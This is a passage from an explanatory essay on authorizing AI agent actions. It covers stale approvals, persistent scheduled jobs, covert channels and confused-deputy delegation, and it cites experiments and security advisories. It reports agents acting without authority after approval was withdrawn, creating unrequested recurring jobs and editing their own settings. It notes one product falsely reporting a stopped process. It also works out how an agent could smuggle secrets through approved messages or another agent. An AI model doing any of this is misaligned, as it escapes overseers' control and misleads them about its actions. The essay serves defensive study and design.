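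The rule also avoids some needless refusals. If two managers approve the same change and one withdraws, the other's approval still fully justifies the change, so it can go ahead.

The check and the change must be a single indivisible operation, or the authority can disappear between them. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small systems, with four authorised and four unauthorised cases each. Rechecking the affected record just before the write let through 9 of the 12 unauthorised changes, including all three in which the authority disappeared after the recheck. A service that ran the full check as part of the write let none through. Both methods allowed all 12 authorised changes.

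Checking an approval and changing a ticket in one indivisible operation is harder when the approvals and tickets belong to separate services. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact change. The ticket service uses up the reservation as it makes the change. If the owner withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the change can still happen until the reservation expires.

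A shorter window reduces this risk but makes more legitimate work fail. In a test with sixteen workers, almost no changes finished within a 0.1-second window when the workers shared one client program, but about 95% did when each worker had its own process. Even a ten-second window leaves little exposure compared with 30 nights.

### Seventeen faults in three products

Approvals have failed in this way in widely used software. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories describing faults, since fixed by the vendors, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent framework OpenClaw. In five of them, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it. For instance, someone could rewrite a script after the user approved it, or the operator could tighten the policy while an approved action waited in a queue.

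In the other twelve, nothing changed between approval and execution, but the approval had never covered what the product did. One product left out some of a command's arguments when it displayed the command for approval, and another ran an approved command in a different folder. A gateway that checks only for changes since the approval would have missed all twelve. These failures do occur, but the counts don't measure how common they are, because thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and the selection rules excluded several kinds of fault.

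Two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, also carry out approved calls without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside world. Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain by changing the facts while a call was waiting for approval. All 28 resulting writes took effect without authority, and an added check refused all 28 in matching runs. In another case, the models bundled two changes to the same ticket into one message, and a person approved both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to the next version, so the second no longer had a valid approval, even though nobody had interfered. LangChain made the second change anyway with all five models.

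### What agents do when their approval disappears

In the OpenHands experiment, coding agents fixed two old bugs in a software library, ran the tests and published the result. After the agent had read the approval, the release service withdrew permission to publish to production, the version that customers use. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still published in all 12 runs when the service checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged. With commit-time authorization, none of the 12 publications went through.

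The design more or less guarantees this contrast, because one service checked the permission and the other didn't. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, the agent switched to a separate test site for which it had permission, as instructed, and in the remaining run it stopped. A refusal therefore need not waste the agent's work if the company provides an authorised alternative. The two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence about either service.

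All the code in those 12 unauthorised publications passed its tests, so a company that measures agents by finished tasks would have counted them as successes. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem with τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. Its scorer compares only the final database with the expected one and gave full credit to changes the agents made after their permission had ended.

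A further experiment tested whether telling an agent that the basis for its approval has changed is enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's service refused to answer in many of its runs.

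| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, while Qwen never did. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it had sent the final request together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

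Some of the runs without a signal were an unfair test of the agent, because nothing it could read would have revealed a withdrawn approval. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the agent's ordinary reading tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of those tasks without authority. Sending the agent notices helps a lot, but a change can always come after the agent last looks, so the service still has to check. Notices don't help with the nightly job, which is a plain script with no model to read them.

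### Cost and limits of the late check

Compared with a program that made the same checks in a simpler form, Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the decision, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore measure the time added by CommitGate's general design. Adding a late check to a system that has none adds more time, since the complete path includes issuing the reservation and using it.

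The larger burden is probably preparation. Someone has to decide which facts each approval depends on, and the systems that hold those facts have to supply signed claims. If the policy leaves out a relevant fact, the service will allow changes it should refuse. A policy can also be too strict. In one test, every approval was tied to the whole ticket, so the service refused the agent's change because of an edit to a field the agent had never read.

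Santos-Grueiro limits the guarantee to effects that pass through a protected service. Suppose the company's mail server requires a current justification for each message. The nightly job's first email then fails because the permission ended at 17:00, even though the job uses a service account. But if the mail server accepts anything from that account, all 30 emails go out, even if the company has protected its tickets and code well. Each service that makes effects permanent needs its own check, and a company can't add one to an outside supplier's service.

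### Comparing the result with the approval

Even a current approval for the exact request may not cover everything the request causes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database contains a trigger, a rule that automatically makes a further change whenever a certain record changes. When the agent marks the invoice as paid, the database reports success, but the trigger also creates a notification that nobody approved.

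Their system, EffectMatch, requires the application to state beforehand which lasting changes it approves. It then runs the request in a database transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel as a whole. While the transaction is open, EffectMatch collects every change, including those made by triggers, and commits the transaction if they match the approved list. Here the extra notification causes a mismatch, so EffectMatch cancels both changes and records a refusal, which also blocks later steps that depend on the payment. EffectMatch can do this because, like KAIROS, it holds the effects until it has checked them.

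Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 206 business tasks from a public benchmark, running each three times. They introduced faults by leaving out or repeating one of the agent's writes. Without a check, the system saved a wrong result as a success in 354 of 618 runs with a missing write and 138 of 618 with a repeated one. EffectMatch saved no wrong results and kept all 618 correct ones from runs without faults. A simpler workflow that cancelled everything whenever a tool reported an error still saved 138 wrong results for each kind of fault.

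In this test, EffectMatch compared results against approved ones that Zhang and colleagues took from earlier successful runs, which a company wouldn't have for a new task. In a smaller test, they worked out the approved results for 12 tasks in advance from the request and the business rules, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 mismatches. This is better evidence, but somebody still had to write the rules, which seems feasible for invoices and refunds but much less so for open-ended work such as programming.

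EffectMatch limits each approval to one execution and marks the approval as used before the first change. Work that continues later counts as part of that execution only if someone registered it in advance and it presents the matching identifiers. A retry needs a new approval. By the same logic, the records assistant's job could run once on the original approval, but each of the other 29 nightly runs would need a new one.

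The comparison might catch such a job even earlier. Creating a scheduled job adds a lasting entry to the scheduler. If EffectMatch covers the scheduler and the approved result doesn't mention a new entry, the two lists differ and the job is never created. Zhang and colleagues did not test this case.

On 18 tasks, EffectMatch typically took 4.35 times as long as direct execution, but the tasks were so short that this added only about a millisecond. For a PostgreSQL database, verifying that no lasting change could be made unobserved raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. If an outside service can neither hold a change for inspection nor give EffectMatch full control of the requests, EffectMatch can detect a mismatch afterwards and stop further steps, but it can't undo what has already happened.

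### Schedules and settings in coding agents

Current coding agents can schedule tasks and run background processes, but Li and colleagues describe these long-running tasks as having no common register and no procedure for shutting them all down. When they resumed an earlier Claude Code session, a scheduled task from that session was still there, but the permission settings in force when the agent created it had not carried over. The task didn't run in their test, which used Claude Code without its interactive screen, so they showed only that the schedule persists.

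Stopping a task was also unreliable. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Each result was the same in all five runs, on one version of each product. The vendors may have changed these behaviors since Li and colleagues notified them.

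All three agents could also write to their own settings files when the user had turned off approval prompts, and Gemini CLI could do so in a mode that automatically approves only file edits. Such an edit may change what the agent can do in later sessions, which would be another kind of deferred effect. Li and colleagues did not test whether the products adopted the new settings.

An agent can set up a standing job even when no attacker is involved. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a contained experiment, agents given routine requests created recurring tasks that had no end date and that nobody had asked for.

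### Ending a standing job

A company can make every job inherit the expiry of the permission that created it. The scheduling server would note that the records assistant's access ended at 17:00 and refuse to start the job at 02:00. This would prevent all 30 emails, including the one the employee wanted. In practice, the company would have to let people give a job its own end date. A gateway could then reject any request to create a job without one.

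Strict expiry also interferes with legitimate long projects. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research agent whose session stayed open while its users were disconnected. A small program detected when each long computation ended and prompted the agent to continue, so the agent didn't have to use tokens on repeated checks. If that program had expired with the user's session, the project would have stalled whenever a computation finished.

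The server that enforces an expiry should use its own clock. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A false date in a note never misled them, because they looked up the real date.

To find standing jobs that are no longer needed, the company could keep an inventory listing each job's owner, the account it uses, the approval behind it and its end date. The company can build this list automatically if agents can create jobs only through one scheduling service. If agents can also start background processes from the shell, the company has to search the machines for them. An agent's report that it has stopped a task may be wrong, so someone has to verify that the process has ended. Someone also has to review the inventory, since it wouldn't have shortened the 30 nights otherwise.

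Disposable environments need less attention, because the company gives the agent a fresh virtual machine for each task and destroys it afterwards, along with any process or schedule inside. A milder version ends only the processes. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026), the runtime ends a local run's background commands when the run finishes, and in the final test all 16 agents exited within a second of their last reply. Each new environment takes time to set up, and any useful work still in progress is lost. Destroying the assistant's machine also wouldn't stop the nightly job, which is on the scheduling server.

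Renewed approval works wherever the job runs, as long as the server or the service receiving the job's requests enforces it. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent resuming a session should ask again before it restores any schedules. A person could approve each of the nightly job's emails, but after a week of identical requests they would probably stop reading the requests. Asking once a week is easier to sustain and would have limited the unwanted emails to about seven.

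Santos-Grueiro's design also allows a standing rule, from which the approval service derives a separate grant for each exact effect. The manager could then approve the nightly total once and withdraw the rule when the auditor's contract ended. The next email would fail without anyone having to find the job. But if the approval service were down at 02:00, the auditor would get nothing that night.

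## Which side channels stay open when every message is checked?

Suppose every email from the records assistant now needs a current approval, goes to an approved address and contains no customer data. A recipient outside the company can still learn something about a customer's record if it affects details that the gateway allows, such as when an email arrives or what meeting time it proposes.

### The confinement problem

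Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data. The operating system can stop the program from opening files without permission, but the customer also wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. Wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

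Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a message to the owner or a file that the owner can read. Others use things that nobody regards as messages. The owner gets a copy of the bill for each use of the program, so the bill can carry information. One program can affect another by opening a file they share, because the other may then find it unavailable. A program that uses the computer heavily slows down other programs, which can measure the slowdown.

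Total isolation would solve the problem, because a program that calls no other program can't send the data anywhere. Lampson rejected it as impractical because it would forbid even ordinary requests to the operating system, since some that look harmless can leak data. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one. Lampson thought this might be feasible but doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. An agent with email, a calendar and a shared repository probably has many more channels than a program had in 1973.

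### Storage, timing and intent

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook from the US National Computer Security Center, sorts covert channels into two types. In a storage channel, one program changes something the computer stores, and another reads it directly or indirectly. In a timing channel, one program varies its use of a shared resource, such as the processor, and another measures the effect on its own response time. For the records assistant, a calendar that outsiders can read could be a storage channel, and the delay before a reply could be a timing channel.

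Gligor sees no fundamental theoretical difference between storage and timing channels, but the distinction matters to an investigator. A calendar change usually leaves a log entry, whereas some timing channels leave almost nothing that is practical to record.

Security researchers usually call a channel covert if a sender uses it deliberately, and a side channel if it leaks information without any sender intending it to. For example, if the assistant takes longer to answer questions about customers with long histories, anyone who times the answers can work out which customers those are.

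The same path can leak information by accident or carry it deliberately, and deliberate use is harder to defend against. Random variation in network speed may hide an accidental pattern in the assistant's response times, but a deliberate sender can repeat the signal or add redundancy until it gets through. Lampson pointed out that any effect a program has on the system, however small, can be used this way, although the transmission may be very slow.

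Lampson used "covert" more narrowly than later writers and classed the bill as a legitimate channel, because its purpose is to inform the owner. An approved email is also a legitimate channel. The company wants the auditor to receive it, so the gateway can't close the channel without stopping the company's business. But the gateway can limit the agent's freedom to choose among acceptable emails.

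### A standard that allows no leakage

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a strict standard called noninterference. As the research institute SRI explains it, one part of a system does not interfere with a second if none of the first part's actions can influence what the second later observes.

In symbols, take a machine whose behaviour depends only on the inputs it has received. Some inputs are secret (H, for high) and the others are public (L, for low). Let w be any sequence of inputs, and let purge_H(w) be the same sequence without the secret ones. If out_L(w) is everything that a public observer sees after w, the machine satisfies noninterference when, for every w,

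out_L(w) = out_L(purge_H(w)).

The observer sees the same thing whether or not the secret inputs occurred, and so can learn nothing about them. The definition covers any channel that the description of the machine includes, even one that nobody has thought of, so it doesn't need to mention bills, files or processor load. It doesn't cover channels that the description omits, so if out_L leaves out the time at which an output appears, a machine can satisfy the equation and still have a timing channel.

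The equation compares two runs, so a gateway that observes only one run cannot determine whether it holds. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the related point that forbidding particular behaviours is not enough to capture such properties.

Few useful systems satisfy noninterference, because most useful answers depend on something private. If customer records count as secret inputs, the assistant violates noninterference by telling the auditor how many accounts the company opened in September, since one more account would have changed the email. A login page violates it by rejecting a wrong password, because the rejection rules out one possible password. Shared hardware adds unwanted violations. According to Gligor, any system in which programs share processors or memory has timing channels, whatever the design of its software. A company therefore has to accept some information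 flow and decide how much to tolerate.

### How much an approved message can carry

Suppose a gateway accepts any of N versions of a message and cannot tell why the agent picked one of them. A recipient who has agreed on a code with the sender can learn up to log₂ N bits from the choice, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A series of m messages offers Nᵐ combinations. A secret of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so the agent needs Nᵐ to be at least 2ᵏ, which means

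m ≥ k / log₂ N.

For example, the assistant may propose a meeting with the auditor in any of 16 acceptable slots, so each proposal can carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A 128-bit secret, a common length for an encryption key, needs at least 128 / 4 = 32 proposals. The real number may be higher, because a colleague may move a meeting or the assistant may have a genuine reason to prefer one slot. Free text gives an agent much more choice. If the gateway would accept a million different wordings, one message could carry almost 20 bits, and seven messages would be enough for the key.

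The table compares the key with a file of one megabyte, or eight million bits.

| Acceptable choices | Bits per message | Messages for a 128-bit key | Messages for a one-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 | 8,000,000 |
| 16 | 4 | 32 | 2,000,000 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 | 1,000,000 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 8 | 500,000 |

If the company allowed only one proposal a day with 16 choices, the limit would effectively prevent theft of the file, which would take almost 5,500 years to send, but would only delay theft of the key, which could be sent in 32 days.

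Going from 16 slots to 8 removes only one bit per message, so the key needs 43 messages instead of 32, whereas halving the number of messages per week doubles the time needed to send the key. Even if the gateway permits only one version of a message, the agent may still be able to choose between sending it and staying silent, which can carry one bit.

Many sensitive facts take fewer bits to convey than a key. Identifying one customer among a million takes about 20 bits, which five meeting proposals can carry, and revealing whether a particular customer has closed an account takes only one bit.

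Engineers usually measure a channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably over a long period. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that capacity can badly mislead anyone protecting a small secret. For a channel without errors, they count the messages that take exactly n units of time, written |Sₙ|. The capacity is the limit of log₂ |Sₙ| / n as n grows. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. The channel's capacity is zero because the total time grows exponentially with the number of bits, but it still delivers four bits without error in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units.

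Leaking the 128-bit key through such a channel would take longer than anyone could wait, but leaking whether a customer had closed an account would take almost no time. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a small message criterion, which considers capacity along with factors such as the length of the message and how faithfully it arrives. The *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a high, continuous rate would compromise. A customer database belongs in both groups, since one fact about one customer can be as sensitive as a large part of the database.

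### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense set limits on leakage in its criteria for evaluating secure computers, which became a department standard in December 1985 and are known as the Orange Book from the colour of the cover. The Orange Book classes a covert channel as high-rate if it can carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It treats channels below one bit per second as acceptable in most applications. Wherever possible, a system must also be able to record the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. The Orange Book accepts slow channels because closing them can be expensive and slow the computer for legitimate users.

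Channels in the same machine can fall on different sides of these thresholds. Gligor calculates a capacity of about 48 bits per second for one channel in a secured version of Unix and about half a bit per second for another.

Gligor also criticises the thresholds for having no basis in any specific policy, and compares two systems to show why one threshold can't suit both. The first system processes 10,000 satellite images. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image, and in an hour it would leak less than 0.2% of the collection. Gligor considers this tolerable, partly because somebody would probably notice the channel being used for that long. The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, the Orange Book's threshold for recording, a key would leak in under 11 minutes. Gligor suggests a limit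 of 0.002 bits per second here, one five-millionth of the rate tolerated for the images, so that a key expires before it has fully leaked.

An agent can leak a secret while staying well below all the historical thresholds. One meeting proposal an hour with 16 choices averages about 0.001 bits per second, roughly a ninetieth of the lowest threshold, but could leak the 128-bit key in 32 hours. The Orange Book is therefore more useful as evidence that military evaluators accepted some leakage than as a source of numbers for a company to copy. A company needs to start from the size of the secret and how long it must stay secret.

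### Information in a refusal

The gateway's replies to the agent can also carry information. Suppose the assistant asks to open a file about an investigation into a named customer. If the reply is "permission denied" rather than "no such file", the assistant learns that the file exists without reading it. If the gateway has r distinguishable replies, each one can carry up to log₂ r bits. A long series of requests could reveal which customers are under investigation.

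*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) studies how a monitor's refusals can leak information. Text planted by an attacker makes an agent request something protected, and the monitor refuses. The agent infers a fact from the refusal and sends it out in a message that looks harmless. Most systems that track sensitive data would miss this leak because they follow the data that tools return, and a refused call returns none. Agents seem able to draw such inferences. Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio (2026) in which frontier agents inferred from blocked actions alone that a hidden monitor was present.

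Chinaei's monitor, called ARM, checks every tool call before it runs. It keeps a graph of earlier calls, the data they returned, and the calls it refused. After a refusal, ARM links the refused call to the next call the agent makes. If such a link leads to the call being checked, ARM refuses that call too. ARM cannot detect whether a refusal influenced the model, so it treats every refusal as if it did.

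Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios and compared it with a deliberately simple monitor that looks for values in earlier tool calls. In the first, the agent tried to read a protected system file and then sent an email saying the file existed. In the second, text from an untrusted email passed through a formatting tool into an outgoing message. In the third, a contact record had a trustworthy name and an untrustworthy address. The simple monitor allowed all three attacks. ARM blocked them all, taking less than a millisecond per decision.

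These results show little more than that the mechanism works as Chinaei designed it to. Each scenario isolates one feature that the simple monitor lacks, so a score of three out of three was almost guaranteed. Chinaei reports no benchmark-scale tests with frontier models and does not say how often ARM refuses harmless calls.

That second figure could be high. Chinaei concedes that ARM may block a harmless call that follows a refusal. Read literally, the published algorithm counts that blocked call as another refusal and links it to the next call, so one mistaken request could stop the rest of the session. Chinaei also concedes that ARM can miss a delayed leak in which the agent transforms the information over several steps, and does not claim that ARM covers timing channels or provides full noninterference.

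A simpler remedy is to make the replies less informative by having the gateway give the same answer whether a file is forbidden or doesn't exist. Both answers would also have to take the same time, or the delay would reveal the difference. Some of the channel would remain, because the agent could still tell a refusal from an approval.

Uninformative replies make errors harder to diagnose. Moskowitz and Kang describe a payroll system in which a secret pay program reads a less secret record of each employee's weekly hours. When it has finished, it sends an acknowledgement so that a less secret program can reset the hours to zero. The pay program could leak information by varying when it sends the acknowledgement. Under an existing proposal, a filter would answer immediately with an empty message. This closes the channel, but the less secret program no longer knows whether the pay program received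 the request, and it may reset the hours before the pay program has read them.

An agent that receives only "refused" has a similar problem, since it can't tell whether to correct a typing error, ask for permission or give up. The company can reduce this problem by naming an authorised alternative in the agent's instructions, as Santos-Grueiro did when coding agents lost permission to publish. The agent then doesn't need a detailed reason for the refusal.

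### What the other remedies cost

Rate limits barely interfere with an agent that seldom has to send anything, as with the auditor's nightly report. If an agent answers customers all day, a limit strict enough to protect a key would stop most of its work. The limit also has to cover all of the company's agents and channels together because, as Gligor notes, several channels can run in parallel. Ten agents that each send one message a day can leak ten times as much as one agent.

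Noise and delay slow a channel but rarely close it. One method Gligor describes, fuzzy time, lets programs see only a randomised clock, so they can't measure timing accurately. It slowed one system by 5 to 6%. Another method runs extra programs that disturb the shared resource at random. This can cut a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%, but it also takes computing power from everyone else. A 75% cut does little to protect a small secret, since the key that could leak through meeting proposals in 32 days could still leak in 128.

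Recording the use of a channel slows the system less and may deter someone who fears getting caught. But Gligor warns that the same operation can be innocent or covert, and that an investigator usually can't recover what leaked, because the sender may have encrypted it. If an agent hid information in the day and time of an approved meeting proposal, for example, the log would show only an ordinary meeting time.

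A company can close many storage channels by removing services that more than one party can write to. Agents that the company thinks are isolated can exchange messages through a shared folder or ticket queue. Separate copies prevent this. Lampson suggested something similar for shared files, where a confined program continues with its own copy if somebody starts to write to the file it is reading. However, with separate copies, people and agents can no longer easily work on the same thing, which is the usual reason for giving an agent access to a shared repository.

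Fixed formats and schedules remove choices that a program could use to signal. Lampson called this masking, where the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that enters the channel. With the bill, the customer would work out the charge in advance from the owner's published prices. For the nightly report, the gateway could send the same sentence at 02:00 every night and fill in a number that it reads directly from the database. If the assistant supplied the number and nobody checked it, the assistant could use the number to signal.

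Masking works well for routine reports, but an agent that can't choose its words or timing can do little more than an ordinary script. As a compromise, a gateway can rewrite outgoing text, like the one in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. Rewriting can remove some of the agent's choices of wording and still let it decide what to write about, but it may also change the meaning.

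The number of acceptable messages matters only if the agent knows the secret. The records assistant doesn't know the company's mail credentials, because the email tool uses them without showing them to the model. The company could handle database passwords and encryption keys the same way, though it would have to build a tool for each use and trust that tool. Customer records are harder to withhold because the agent needs them to answer questions about customers. But an agent rarely needs to read a password or key to have a tool use it, so the company can often withhold these secrets, which rate limits protect least.

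## What changes when another agent or a person carries out the action?

A tool can use a database password without showing it to the records assistant, but the assistant can still ask the tool to do things with that password. It can also ask another agent or a colleague, who may have permissions that the assistant lacks. The assistant's gateway checks only what the assistant tries to do. If a colleague who has permission to send a file does so because the assistant asked, only the assistant's internal message to the colleague passes through that gateway.

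### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true because he changed some inessential details. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write any file in that directory.

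Tymshare's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked the request and applied its rules correctly, but it checked only the compiler's authority and had no information about on whose behalf the compiler was acting. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence for SYSX, and it had no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

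Changing the compiler wouldn't have solved this. If it refused to write output to other directories, customers would lose a useful feature. If it refused to write to any file in SYSX, it would block users with legitimate access to that directory. Refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities. This helped until some programs needed more than two and the same problem came up with permissions unrelated to files.

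A confused deputy needs four conditions:

- The intermediary may do something that the requester may not. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes this as (user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R, where R is the set of permitted pairs. Its example is a user without access to the personnel database who asks an agent that has access to show everyone's salary.
- The requester can choose the target. GNU's *confused deputy* page describes this as a separation of designation from authorization: one party names the object and another supplies the permission.
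- The check considers only the intermediary's permissions.
- The intermediary complies without finding out what the requester may do.

Agents built on language models easily meet the compliance condition. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as legitimate. Better training might help, but the defence would then depend on the model's judgement. Most proposals therefore change what the check covers.

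### Authority from identity and authority from the request

In most companies, a service checks a caller's permissions by looking up its identity, so a reporting agent has the same permissions whether it is working for the finance director or the records assistant.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. In his solution, the compiler holds its own capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the output file. A user who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one on, and typing the file's name doesn't grant access to it. The compiler uses its own capability to write statistics and the user's to write output, so it no longer has to work out who may write to which file.

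When agents delegate to one another, designers usually add a stricter rule: the authority behind a delegated action must not exceed what every party in the chain holds. Let A₀ be the set of actions open to the person who started the task, and A₁ to Aₙ the sets open to the agents that handled it in turn. For this task, the last agent may take only the actions in

Eₙ = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, computes authority one step at a time, as Eᵢ = Eᵢ₋₁ ∩ Aᵢ. Authority can therefore shrink or stay the same when one agent hands work to another, but never grow. Prohibitions accumulate, so nobody further down the chain can drop one.

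The result depends on how finely the company describes its permissions. Muruaga's basic version keeps separate lists of resources, actions and classes of data. If an agent may read the customer database and write to the repository, its lists contain both actions and both resources, so it may also write to the database. Somebody can prevent this by writing an optional map of which actions go with which resources.

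### A reporting agent with wider access

Suppose the company also has a reporting agent that files returns with the financial regulator. This agent is allowed to read the finance ledger and upload full account files to outside portals, as an exception to the rule that no customer records may leave the company. An employee asks the records assistant to get September's account details to the auditor. The assistant tries to email the file, but the gateway blocks the attachment. The assistant then asks the reporting agent to upload the same file to the auditor's portal.

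| Action | Employee | Records assistant | Reporting agent | Allowed for this task under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email totals to the auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the finance ledger | No | No | Yes | No |
| Upload account files to an outside portal | No | No | Yes | No |

Without the rule, the records leave the company, because the assistant's gateway allows an internal message that contains no customer data and the reporting agent's gateway allows an upload that agent may make. With the rule, the upload request carries the whole chain, and the gateway refuses it because neither the employee nor the assistant may upload account files. The reporting agent can still prepare a total and email it.

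The rule works only if the infrastructure records the chain, since an agent could misreport who had asked it, and preserves it through every hand-over. If the assistant leaves its request in a shared ticket queue and the reporting agent picks it up as a fresh task, the recorded chain may begin with the reporting agent. The intersection is then everything the reporting agent is allowed to do.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that real chains can also split and merge. If the reporting agent compiles one file from two employees' requests, the system has to keep the two chains separate or limit the file to what both employees are allowed to see.

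*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that lacks a permission and launches a second agent that has it. The intersection rule covers this case if the new agent's authority for the task derives from its creator's. The same work warns that delegates can keep running after someone terminates their supervisor, so cancelling a task must also end the authority of every agent further down the delegation chain.

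### What the 2026 systems tested

Popular tools for building agents don't supply such a rule by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined the LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen frameworks and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of the other two, and read the protocol's specification. None of the frameworks, as installed, stopped a hijacked agent from calling tools outside its task. The protocol ties each access token to one server, but doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

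Many servers would have trouble applying the rule at all. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 7,973 live servers that use the protocol and found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication, according to Dantuluri and Sundi. A server that doesn't know who is calling can't compare the caller's permissions with anyone else's.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that gives each agent a signed token for its part of the task and checks every tool call against it. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent with a broad, shared credential could take all 8,100 available actions. With the broker, it could take exactly the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5, so that figure mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were. The more useful finding is that the number of actions the sub-agent could take no longer grew with the number of systems around it. The simulation used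 no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) used live models in *DelegateGuard*. In their system, a trusted program turns the user's task into a grant that lists the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the destinations, and how many more times agents may delegate the work. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one. A monitor outside the model checks each action and refuses it if anyone has revoked any grant in the chain.

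The DelegateGuard evaluation covered five office workflows, such as summarising a contract, in which planted text tried to misdirect the agent doing the delegated work. Two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked all of them. This result was guaranteed because the test was designed so that each of these proposals exceeded the permissions granted to the agent. In a test with longer conversations, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without protection and in 9 of 45 with it.

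All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, in which the agent's legitimate task was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that such leaks are unavoidable with any monitor that ignores the content and amount of data. A harmless comment and one containing a secret use the same permission, so the monitor must allow both or neither. The reporting agent could likewise put a customer's details in an email to the auditor, since everyone in the chain is allowed to send such emails.

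Another test compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences on 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority. DelegateGuard and an ordinary list of permitted destinations let through the same three leaks. A monitor that searched outgoing content let through none, but it refused four of five legitimate tasks. In ten further cases, a worker acted after its task was cancelled or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list allowed them. A company whose agents seldom delegate may therefore gain little from using DelegateGuard instead of a good list.

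Muruaga tested chains of two to eight hand-overs in 99 scenarios, and all gave the expected result, which is evidence that the program implements the rule correctly. On AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks was 13.9 percentage points lower under Muruaga's system, or 8.6 points lower when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. But the system applies six checks together, and AgentDojo gives a single agent a set of tools. Nobody has yet measured how much the intersection rule alone reduces task completion in a real chain of agents.

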